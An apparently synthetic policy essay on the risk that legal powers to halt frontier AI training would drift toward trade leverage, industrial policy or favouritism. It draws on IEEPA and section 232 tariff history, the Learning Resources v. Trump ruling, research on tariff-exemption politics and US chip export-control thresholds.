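# How prone legal stop powers over AI training would be to mission drift

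## Stop powers over AI training and the risk of mission drift

A stop power over artificial intelligence is legal authority to order a developer to halt the training, release or operation of an AI model. Current proposals mostly aim it at frontier models, the most capable of their time. They would also make it a standing authority, which officials could use repeatedly without a new law each time. Supporters want the power for emergencies, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or one that its own developer can no longer control. The worry is that a government would come to use it for other purposes, which scholars call mission drift or function creep. The likelihood of such drift matters in deciding whether a legislature should grant the power and what limits the law should include.

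### Why training is the easiest stage to stop

A model acquires its abilities during training. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data, adjusting the model's weights as they go. These weights are the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The whole process, from start to finish, is called a training run. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of individual calculations.

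The scale of a training run makes it easy to find. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. Most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres, and crude methods can stop a run there. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and outside measurements that reveal what kind of work a data centre is doing. They judge that controls at the data centre face no technological hurdles, whereas hardware features that would enforce usage rules from inside the chip lack even working prototypes. A government would hardly need any of this to stop a domestic company that obeys the law, because a letter backed by penalties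 would be enough.

Stopping a release or a use is different from stopping training. Once training ends, the model is a file (around one terabyte for the top open models), and the training process leaves many copies on many chips. Nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that a developer has deleted them all. A stop on release forbids the developer to sell access or publish the weights, but the developer can still run the model in-house. A stop on use shuts off a service that customers already have, as happened when Anthropic took two models offline after a US government order in June 2026.

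The difference that matters most for mission drift is the evidence available to the official. An official who blocks a release has a model to test, and one who cuts off a service may have a record of harm, but one who halts a training run has only a forecast. Proponents want the power precisely because it allows an early stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments must act before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards they would have to control the running of models as well as the training, by much more invasive means. That is a good argument for stopping early, but an early stop also means that the trigger, the finding an official must make before using the power, concerns something that does not exist yet and that few people outside the company could check.

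### The off switch and the pause button

The idea of a standing stop power over AI training took its present form in a handful of papers from 2025. Most came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think AI development, on its present course, is likely to end in human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published that May, Barnett and Scher (2025) proposed an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They ultimately want a global moratorium that might last decades, but for now they ask only that governments preserve the option of one. They argue that building the switch commits nobody to using it and does not require everyone to agree about the risk.

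In September 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues) proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a package of hardware limits, chip tracking and licensing rules meant to make very large training runs impossible without permission. One component, offline licensing, would allow each chip a limited number of calculations, after which its owner would have to apply for more and a regulator could refuse. Another, model locking, would encrypt the weights during training so that a model could leave its secure chips only with a key from an oversight body. Model locking would restrict only the model's release, since the lab could still use it internally.

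The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues released in November would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They set these limits low on purpose, because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

These numbers show a trade-off in the choice of trigger. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour a limit on computation over tests of what a model can do, because tests miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and a count of operations is objective. They admit that the count is only an indirect proxy for risk. A computation threshold is hard to fudge, but it catches harmless runs along with dangerous ones, so whoever issues licences must still use discretion to decide which harmless runs may proceed.

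One reason to build the capacity to halt AI training before deciding to use it is that building it takes time. Barnett and colleagues note that most plans for a halt depend on technology that is not ready, and that tracking chips gets harder the longer governments wait. Barnett also argues that there are no clear indicators of a point of no return, so a government waiting for proof may get it too late. Both arguments seem sound, though limited, and a legislature would probably draft such a law badly in the middle of an emergency.

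A power built before people agree on its purpose will have a loosely defined purpose. Barnett and Scher present this as an advantage. They write that the off switch would also help against terrorism, the spread of dangerous capabilities and unauthorised use, so people who doubt the extinction argument should support it too. Barnett observes that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is largely the same as the infrastructure for halting it. This helps to assemble a coalition, but its members will want different things from the same infrastructure once they have it.

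The proponents recognise some of this danger. Barnett and Scher concede that an off switch "would pose some risk of being abused for authoritarian ends", and they list how to secure it against "illegitimate power grabs" as an open research question. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge a "significant expansion" of governmental authority over AI development. Scher and colleagues grant that governments could misuse centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the default path is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every mental task), perhaps one to ten individuals would control it. They suggest multilateral control, a narrow scope and transparency as safeguards.

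That reply may well be right about dictatorship, but it does not help much with the more ordinary possibility that a trade negotiator uses the stop power as leverage. The safeguard these authors rely on most, enforcement by many states together, is also missing when one country passes a stop power for itself. Barnett and Scher mention a purely domestic American switch as a possible minimal version. A national law of that kind would carry the risk they warn about, with only scope and transparency left to contain it.

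### Three forms of mission drift

Mission drift is the use of a power for ends other than the one for which the legislature granted it. The academic literature on it developed from work on databases and surveillance. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" and that none had set out to define it. The paper defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Changes to a stop power can also be imperceptible and contestable, because each step looks like a modest extension of the last and people can disagree in good faith about whether the result is still the same power.

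Drift in a stop power could take three forms, which call for different remedies. In one, officials read an unchanged statute more broadly, for instance by counting the loss of a domestic industry's lead as "a threat to national security". Vague purposes make this more likely. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes an "objective drift" in US controls on AI chip exports, where the debate moved away from preventing threats and toward industrial competitiveness and bargaining. It attributes the drift to policymakers never having specified what "weaponization" the controls should prevent. Without that definition, the policy could change without meeting a fixed standard of evidence.

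Mission drift can also occur when a law written for a few frontier developers comes to cover many more companies and models than the danger justifies. This is hard to diagnose because some growth is legitimate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² within three years to keep catching models of the same ability. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly factor as high as sixty. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want regulators to have the power to revise thresholds quickly, and they point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission do so without a full vote of Parliament. They are right that a fixed number would soon be useless. But an agency that can lower a threshold on its own authority can also use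 that power to choose whom to regulate, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it was doing that or keeping up with better algorithms.

Officials can also use a stop power as a pretext. With no change to the statute or the paperwork, an official makes the finding that the law requires, about a company that the law plainly covers, but issues the order for another reason. Motives can be mixed. If a model may pose a real danger and its developer has annoyed the president, a court shown only the evidence of danger would have little to object to.

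Weakening the limits on a power can make mission drift easier, even though it isn't drift itself. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), Naarttijärvi describes surveillance laws whose aim stayed much the same while their safeguards eroded, typically after someone argued that the safeguards were making the power ineffective. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that government uses of AI in a crisis, such as contact-tracing apps, make exceptional authority routine if they outlast the crisis, and it recommends clauses that end them automatically. A standing stop power without such a clause would be permanent from the start.

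### Other ends, and what might invite them

Four secondary uses, ends other than the one that justified the power, seem worth taking seriously. The examples are invented.

- Industrial policy, or support for favoured firms, regions or domestic production: an official lets a halted run resume once the developer agrees to buy American-made chips.
- Trade leverage, or pressure on another country in a negotiation: a government halts a foreign company's run on its soil and offers to lift the order if the company's home state cuts a tariff.
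- Content control, or influence over the text a model produces: officials cite a biological-weapons risk against a developer whose model gives answers they find politically offensive.
- Competitive advantage, or a gain for one company over its rivals: a developer persuades officials to halt a competitor's run and uses the months to catch up.

In the first two cases, the original order could be justified. Drift begins when the official demands something in return for lifting it. Officials' discretion to grant relief through an exemption, a licence or the end of an order therefore needs as much scrutiny as the stop itself.

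Four features of a stop power might affect how often officials give in to these temptations. The first is the opacity of the trigger. If only a few specialists can check a finding, an official can more easily make it for the wrong reasons. The second is leverage, the amount a company stands to lose from an order, which affects how much a government could ask for in return for relief. The third is secrecy, which might matter because courts, legislators and journalists cannot object to an order they never see. The fourth is rarity, or how seldom a real emergency calls for the power. Rarity could reduce abuse by giving officials few occasions for it, but it could also make abuse harder to spot, because there would be no run of ordinary cases to compare an odd one with.

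### The lack of a direct record

No government has yet used a law made for halting AI training, and very few such laws exist. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that seven contain binding requirements to stop something. Only one of those provisions, article 93(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, applies to the general-purpose models that frontier developers train, and it covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model on the market. The US Congress has enacted no stop power. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was an export-control measure.

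Harm can also continue because nobody has the power to stop it. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept. In 632 of them, a stop was possible in principle but something needed for it was missing, and in 506 of those 632 it was legal authority rather than technology. This is a fair argument for giving somebody the authority to intervene against harms such as deepfakes and biased risk scores, which are common in the database. It is a weak argument for a power over training, because the incidents involve systems already in use, and where the system was an autonomous agent, the gap was technical in 30 of 35 cases.

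Any judgement about how officials would use a stop power over training must therefore rest on analogy and on the texts of bills, such as the AI Kill Switch Act that members of Congress introduced in July 2026. A bill shows what officials could lawfully do and which safeguards would constrain them, but not what they will do under pressure. Older powers show how officials have acted under pressure, but the well-known cases are well known because the power grew, and hardly anyone writes the history of an emergency power that stayed within its limits. A fair comparison needs at least one power that a legislature granted for technical safety, alongside the sanctions and trade laws that critics usually cite.

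## How sanctions and tariff laws outgrew their first purposes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the main legal basis of US sanctions. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Under both laws, as under the proposed AI stop powers, an official who formally finds a threat can stop private companies from doing business. Both laws have since become tools of general trade policy. By September 2025 the Trump administration had used them to push the average US tariff to its highest level since the 1930s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Tariff Actions in the 119th Congress*. The laws came to be used this way largely because of how Congress worded them and who applies them.

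### A reform that kept the old wording

With IEEPA, Congress tried to correct mission drift in an earlier law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. That act gave presidents control over commerce with wartime enemies. A few days after Pearl Harbor, Congress added a power to "regulate" imports, which presidents could use in peacetime emergencies as well as in war. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on a wide range of imports under other statutes, and when importers sued, the government defended the surcharge under the 1917 act. A House committee complained in 1977 that successive presidents had turned the relevant section "into something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted that complaint in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

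Congress passed two laws to limit emergency powers. The journalist Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, the oldest being Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and required presidents to renew any new emergency every year. A year later, Congress confined the 1917 act to wartime and passed IEEPA, which created separate powers for peacetime emergencies. But Congress copied the 1917 act's phrase about regulating imports into the new law.

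To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's economy, foreign policy or national security. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit almost any transaction involving property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest, without a prior agency investigation or approval from anyone outside the White House. The law exempts personal communications and "informational materials", but lawyers do not know whether that exemption would cover AI model weights sent overseas, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

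The trigger's strict-sounding adjectives have excluded very little in practice, partly because the law has no test for what is unusual and partly because much ordinary trade could be described as a threat to "the economy" from abroad.

A president can renew a national emergency with a short notice. In September 2024, the president extended for another year the emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the ground that the terrorist threat continued. The notice appears in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. The first IEEPA emergency, which President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, is still in effect. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records its latest extension in November 2025.

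A president can extend an emergency much more easily than Congress can end one. Under the original 1976 procedure, the two houses could end an emergency by a resolution that the president did not have to sign. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, and Congress then substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Naarttijärvi found a similar erosion of safeguards in surveillance law, but in this case nobody set out to weaken the safeguard. A court removed it for unrelated reasons, and Congress never found an equally strong replacement.

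The number of ongoing "international emergencies" has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Casey (2024) counts 77 emergencies declared under the law, 46 of them still in force, in the September 2025 update of *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Presidents declared about seven national emergencies of all kinds per four-year term from 1981 to the start of 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review, and the pace has been much faster since.

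These counts make the abuse look worse than it was. A president has to declare an emergency even to freeze a warlord's assets, so many of the 77 declarations only authorise narrow sanctions programmes that few people would object to. But as officials got used to signing these declarations and members of Congress got used to ignoring them, the word "emergency" stopped meaning much. A declaration with far larger consequences could go through the same procedure.

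### From Iranian assets to everyone's imports

The law's first target, in 1979, was Iran, where Americans were being held hostage. In 1985 President Reagan used it against South Africa over apartheid, which was much more a moral and diplomatic matter than a danger to the United States. A 1995 order extended the targets beyond states to private groups by prohibiting transactions with people who threatened to disrupt the Middle East peace process. The United States banned diamonds from insurgents in Sierra Leone in 2001 and declared an emergency over foreign hackers in 2015. Casey's list of later targets includes people connected with the International Criminal Court.

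Most of these steps are easy to defend one at a time. Armed groups and hackers can now do the kind of harm that only states could do in 1977, so a law limited to states would have become outdated. A sanctions lawyer from 1979 would have recognised the 1995 order as a modest extension, and a lawyer from 1995 could have said the same about the hacking order, which is close to what Koops meant by imperceptible change.

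An open emergency can also authorize measures that nobody had in mind when the president declared it. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, so the government could learn who was renting computers to train powerful models. The Institute for Law & AI traces the legal basis to the 2015 hacking emergency. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024. Checking customers seems reasonable and has some connection to hacking, but the president did not have to declare or defend an emergency about AI to require it.

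President Trump took a much larger step in early 2025 when he used IEEPA to impose tariffs, which no president had done in the law's first 48 years. He declared two emergencies, one over illegal drugs and the other over "large and persistent" trade deficits. In response to the first, the administration imposed a 25 percent duty on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. In response to the second, it imposed at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner and more on dozens of them.

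The rates then changed quickly. The drug tariff on China doubled to 20 percent after a month. The trade-deficit tariff on China rose from 34 to 84 percent, and to 125 percent the next day, which brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. Later orders exempted beef, coffee and some fertilisers. In August 2025 the president imposed a tariff on India for buying Russian oil. He reduced it in February 2026 after India, by the government's account, promised to stop. He was plainly using trade as leverage, although getting India to stop buying Russian oil was at least a foreign-policy aim of the sort IEEPA mentions.

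### The ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump*

Small businesses and twelve states sued over the tariffs. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs, and on 9 September 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the cases (Congressional Research Service, *Court Decisions Regarding Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2025). On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs.

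Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion relied mostly on the statute's wording. The statute uses nine verbs for what a president may do, including "investigate", "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and none of them is about raising money. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. The government could not name any other federal law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Reading "regulate" to include taxing would also make part of the statute unconstitutional, because the same phrase covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

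Three of the six (Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett) also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language from Congress before concluding that it delegated a power of vast economic or political importance. They noted that every actual tariff law has limits on rates, duration or procedure, while the government read IEEPA as having none. They quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three (Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson) thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

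Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined, is the best available defence of reading such laws broadly. He argued that if Congress had wanted to rule out tariffs in 1977, it would hardly have reused language under which an appeals court had upheld Nixon's surcharge in 1975. By then the Supreme Court had also approved import fees under a similarly loose phrase in section 232, in 1976. Kavanaugh thought the majority had left an absurd gap, because a president may still use IEEPA to block every import from China but not to charge a one-dollar duty on any of them.

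The broader argument behind this is that Congress cannot foresee what hostile governments will do, so it deliberately gives presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs, and judges who later narrow the law's wording override that choice. On this view, bargaining is also an intended use of the power, and the Court itself had called frozen assets a "bargaining chip" in a 1981 case about Iranian assets. Kavanaugh wrote that if Congress regrets a broad grant, it can amend the law or refuse to fund its use.

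On this view, much of what critics call drift is a flexible law working as intended. That seems right about the sanctions on hackers and many of the other extensions before 2025, but it is less convincing about the tariffs. The 1977 House committee complained about this kind of expansion, and it would be odd for a Congress that feared open-ended powers to grant an unlimited power to tax. Kavanaugh's one-dollar example is clever, but embargoes and tariffs give a government different incentives. Both raise prices, but an embargo brings in no revenue, so a president has some reason to lift it when the threat passes, while a tariff brings in money for as long as it lasts.

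His point about Congress's other tools is formally correct, but the president could also veto a bill to change the law or cut off the money, and 46 emergencies were open in September 2025.

### The other tariff laws

Kavanaugh predicted that the decision would not constrain presidents much, because they could impose most of the same tariffs under other statutes. Within hours of the ruling, the administration ordered replacement tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The trade blog Textiles and Trade (2026) identifies the order as Proclamation 11012, dated the same day.

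Section 122 was one of five laws on Kavanaugh's list.

| Law | What officials must find | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | "Large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits | 15 percent, for 150 days |
| Section 201, Trade Act of 1974 | Imports are a substantial cause of serious injury to a US industry, or threaten to be | Investigation and public hearings by an independent commission; 50 percent cap |
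| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | A foreign practice is unjustifiable and burdens US commerce | Investigation, talks with the country concerned, published findings |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | A foreign country burdens or disadvantages US commerce | 50 percent cap |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Imports threaten to impair national security | Investigation and report by the Commerce Department; no cap on rate or duration |

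The switch did constrain the administration, which could no longer charge 145 percent or change rates overnight without limit. The section 122 tariffs also had to end in July 2026 unless Congress extended them. The plaintiffs had argued that Congress wrote section 122 for trade deficits, so in one sense the ruling pushed the president back to the proper law. Congress had put a ceiling and an end date in that law in 1974, and those limits mattered once the president lost the unlimited alternative.

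A court defeat under one statute did not end the tariff policy. The ruling removed the legal basis for many of the previous year's tariffs, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted, but did not affect those under section 232. When several laws overlap, a company that wins its case may face much the same burden the next day under a different provision, and has to start again with a new legal argument.

### Section 232 and the meaning of national security

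A section 232 case starts with an investigation by the Commerce Department, which consults the Defense Department. The secretary of commerce then reports whether an article is being imported in amounts or circumstances that threaten to impair national security. If so, the president may "adjust the imports" of that article and its derivatives (products made from it).

This looks like a better safeguard than IEEPA's bare declaration, since somebody has to gather evidence and write it down, but the statute doesn't define national security. Officials are to consider the country's defence needs, as well as unemployment, lost government revenue and the effect of foreign competition on individual domestic industries, and to recognise "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation" to its security. An investigator can therefore honestly find that competition from a close ally threatens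 national security because it harms the economic welfare of steelworkers.

The Supreme Court accepted a broad reading of section 232 early. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), it unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil, although the provision he used referred only to adjusting imports. Roberts left that precedent in place in 2026, distinguishing section 232 from IEEPA because section 232 lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary" and mentions duties in a neighbouring clause.

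Oil had an obvious connection with defence, and steel has one up to a point. In March 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, and by that summer they covered the European Union, Canada and Mexico. In 2025 the second Trump administration used section 232 to impose tariffs on cars and car parts, copper, lumber, heavy trucks, upholstered furniture and kitchen cabinets. It later added certain advanced chips, in connection with their sale to China.

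One could make a security argument for each of these, as one could for nearly anything a country makes. Car factories can build military vehicles in a war, and the armed forces use timber. The derivatives clause also makes expansion easier. Once steel is on the list, officials can add products made of steel without starting from the beginning, and the domestic makers of those products have a strong incentive to ask.

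The Commerce investigation does not stop this. It adds some delay and a written rationale, which are worth having, but it is not an independent check on the finding, because the secretary who signs the report works for the president who wants the tariff. A trigger for AI would have the same weakness if a political appointee made the finding and "national security" included American leadership in AI.

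### Who gets an exemption

Tariffs this broad hurt American companies that depend on imported parts, so governments usually offer exemptions. The 2018 metals tariffs had a fairly open exemption procedure. A company asked the Commerce Department to exclude a specific product, Commerce posted the request online, and anyone could object, including American producers who would benefit if the request failed. Commerce decided in consultation with other agencies, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Companies filed about 106,000 requests, and Commerce rejected about 19,000 of them as incomplete or wrong. The administration stopped accepting new requests in February 2025.

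The US Trade Representative (USTR), an official in the president's executive office, alone decided which products to exempt from the 2018 and 2019 section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods. USTR announced three criteria: whether the tariff would severely harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China's industrial plans. An exemption lasted one year, applied retroactively from the start of the tariff, and covered every company that imported the same product.

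Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether politics affected these decisions. From 52,747 applications, they kept the 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete data. USTR had approved 14.6 percent of those. They then matched each applicant with its lobbying expenses and the campaign contributions of its political action committee, the fund through which a company's employees and associates give to candidates. All the spending dated from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs were announced, so companies were unlikely to have donated to get out of them.

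Their main tool was a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the probability of a yes. The model included the company's size, profitability and industry, the type of product, and the official criteria. A contribution total one standard deviation higher (a fairly large but unexceptional difference between companies) changed the chance of approval as follows:

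- Money to Republicans, who held the White House, raised it by 3.94 percentage points.
- Money to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points.
- Lobbying expenses raised it by 2.15 points.

The effect of Republican contributions is about a quarter of the 14.6 percent base rate. The penalty for Democratic contributions is more disturbing, because it is hard to see what useful information USTR could have drawn from a company's gifts to the opposition. Lobbying, by contrast, may help because a lobbyist explains a company's problem well, which leads officials to a better decision.

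The official criteria still mattered more. USTR almost never approved products on a list connected with China's industrial plan, and being on that list was by far the strongest predictor in the model. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 of the 1,024 approvals in their sample, or about one in eleven. The gross distortion must be larger, because the net figure is the number of approvals companies gained through their politics minus the number they lost.

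These results call for caution because the data cover only one administration, and companies that give to Republicans may differ from other companies in ways the model misses. The lobbying result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between states. The results for contributions held up in that test. They also held up when the researchers excluded Republican-leaning states, companies in states whose senators opposed a major trade agreement, or the industries that give most to Republicans. Hiring lobbyists who had worked or would later work for the administration made a detectable difference, but giving to the president's inauguration did not. Overall, the evidence for some favouritism seems fairly strong, but the exact size of the effect is much less certain.

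The researchers ran the same kind of test on 14,671 requests under the metals tariffs and found no effect of political spending. They credit the greater openness and the inspector general. That may be right, and it is encouraging for anyone designing a stop power, because the same administration ran both programmes in the same years. However, Commerce approved nearly 89 percent of the metals requests in the sample, and political connections make little difference when almost everyone gets relief. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of oversight from the effect of the high approval rate.

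USTR posted the applications and decisions in the China programme publicly, but this did not prevent favouritism. Investors seem to have taken the favouritism into account. An approval raised a company's share price by about half a percent over five days, worth some $51 million for the median company. But the rise was around 2 percent for companies whose politics and products had made approval look unlikely, and close to nothing for those that had looked likely to be approved. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers conclude that federal institutions do not prevent an administration from using exemptions to reward supporters and punish opponents.

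The China programme gives some support to the worry that officials would trade relief from a stop order for favours. The risk may be greater for frontier AI than it was for tariffs. A tariff exemption applied to every importer of the same product, so rewarding one company also helped its rivals, whereas permission to resume a training run could go to a single developer.

### Why the drift was hard to undo

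Drift becomes harder to reverse once other people depend on it. The Leadership Now Project estimates that the government had collected over $130 billion under the IEEPA tariffs by the time the Supreme Court ruled. Thomson Reuters' *Supreme Court tariff ruling in Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* puts the potential refunds at up to $175 billion. The government had told the Court that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and that the agreements reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts, in a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, treated those sums as a reason to doubt that Congress had granted such a power in passing. Kavanaugh worried about the refunds and about trade deals whose status was now uncertain. A more cautious court might have been reluctant to strike down the tariffs for those reasons. A halt to AI training brings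 in no money by itself, so there would be less financial pressure to keep it in place, at least if officials could not charge for lifting it.

Even on an expedited schedule, the correction also took about a year from the first tariffs. Importers can get a refund with some trouble, but a developer that loses a year while its competitors continue cannot get that year back. A favourable judgment by then might be worth very little.

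Most importantly, the Court corrected only one kind of drift. The challengers won because IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. They also argued that persistent trade deficits were not an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but the majority did not decide that question. The government argued that courts cannot review an emergency declaration at all. An article in Lawfare argues that judges should examine emergency claims more closely when there are signs of bad faith, but the ruling did not require them to.

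A developer facing a stop order would therefore be in a weaker position than the importers were. If Congress passes a law that plainly authorises officials to halt a training run, the developer could not argue, as the importers did, that the action taken is missing from the law's list of permitted actions. It would have to challenge the finding of danger itself, and the importers' victory would not help with that.

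## How chip export controls became a source of revenue and bargaining power

US controls on AI chip exports are the closest precedent for a stop power over training. They apply to the same industry, and whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its measured performance, much as a training run would need permission above a set number of operations. In January 2026, little more than three years after the first chip rule, the government began charging 25 percent on sales that it had previously refused on security grounds. This happened even though a published number ought to leave officials less discretion than a phrase like "national security", which did little to limit the use of section 232.

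### How the rules define a controlled chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first chip rule in October 2022 and revised it a year later. The rule's aims were mainly military. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the controls by citing China's use of advanced chips for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly through AI models trained on those chips.

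The revised rule relies on two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the amount of arithmetic a chip can do each second, weighted by the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Engineers count that step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one can calculate TPP by multiplying the operations per second on the maker's data sheet by the length of the numbers in bits. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The rules use it to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

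The controls apply to a data-centre chip at any of these levels:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 2,400 or more, with a density of 1.6 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 3.2 or more

Nvidia's H20 shows how a chip can stay under the limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Because that is more than 1,600, its density also had to stay below 3.2, so it needed more than 740 square millimetres of silicon (2,368 ÷ 3.2). Nvidia kept the large die of its Hopper generation, about 814 square millimetres, which gave the H20 a density of about 2.9. The H200, a Hopper chip that wasn't scaled down to meet the limits, has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the highest limit.

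Nvidia had earlier tailored versions of its A100 and H100, the A800 and H800, to the 2022 limits (Chiao 2023, *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*). A company that designs a product to a published limit is obeying that limit, even if this could be called evasion, and the H20 did have less than a sixth of the H200's TPP. The weakness is in using TPP as the measure, because it counts raw arithmetic, which matters most for training. IFP found that the H20 was still highly competitive on price for some of the work of running finished models.

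### The letter that overrode the threshold

Under the export regulations, officials can restrict products below a published threshold, so staying below it does not protect a company. A company needs a licence to export an otherwise unrestricted product if it knows the buyer will use the product for certain purposes, such as building missiles. Officials can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export carries a risk of such use and requires it to get a licence from then on. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that these letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment of ordinary rulemaking, and that the government has used them to block chip sales to China. Speed has a legitimate purpose here. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2023 that six months' warning of the first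 chip rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected $5.5 billion in charges as a result, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia, as quoted by Verdict, said the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China".

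Officials had some basis for this. A group quoted in the Fidelity article said that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of existing limits on supercomputers. But almost any data-centre chip could end up in a supercomputer, so the same reasoning would cover every product below the published thresholds. The chip had not changed and China still had supercomputers, but three months later the administration "quietly reversed its policy", as Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

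### From a 15 percent share to a 25 percent tariff

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the newly licensed sales to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The deal appeared to conflict with the constitutional ban on export taxes and with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which bans licence application fees. But the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences, and preferred keeping 85 percent of the revenue to losing the sales. The deal probably raised little money, since Chinese regulators soon banned imports of the H20, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

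The next deal came on 8 December 2025, when the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. By the government's measure, the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, whose sale to China officials had stopped in April.

This time the administration used formal rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review applications for such chips case by case from 15 January 2026, instead of presuming refusal. The rule's summary does not list payment as a condition. On the same day, a 25 percent tariff under section 232 took effect on a narrow group of advanced chips "not intended for use in the United States", according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted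 25% Section 232 tariff*.

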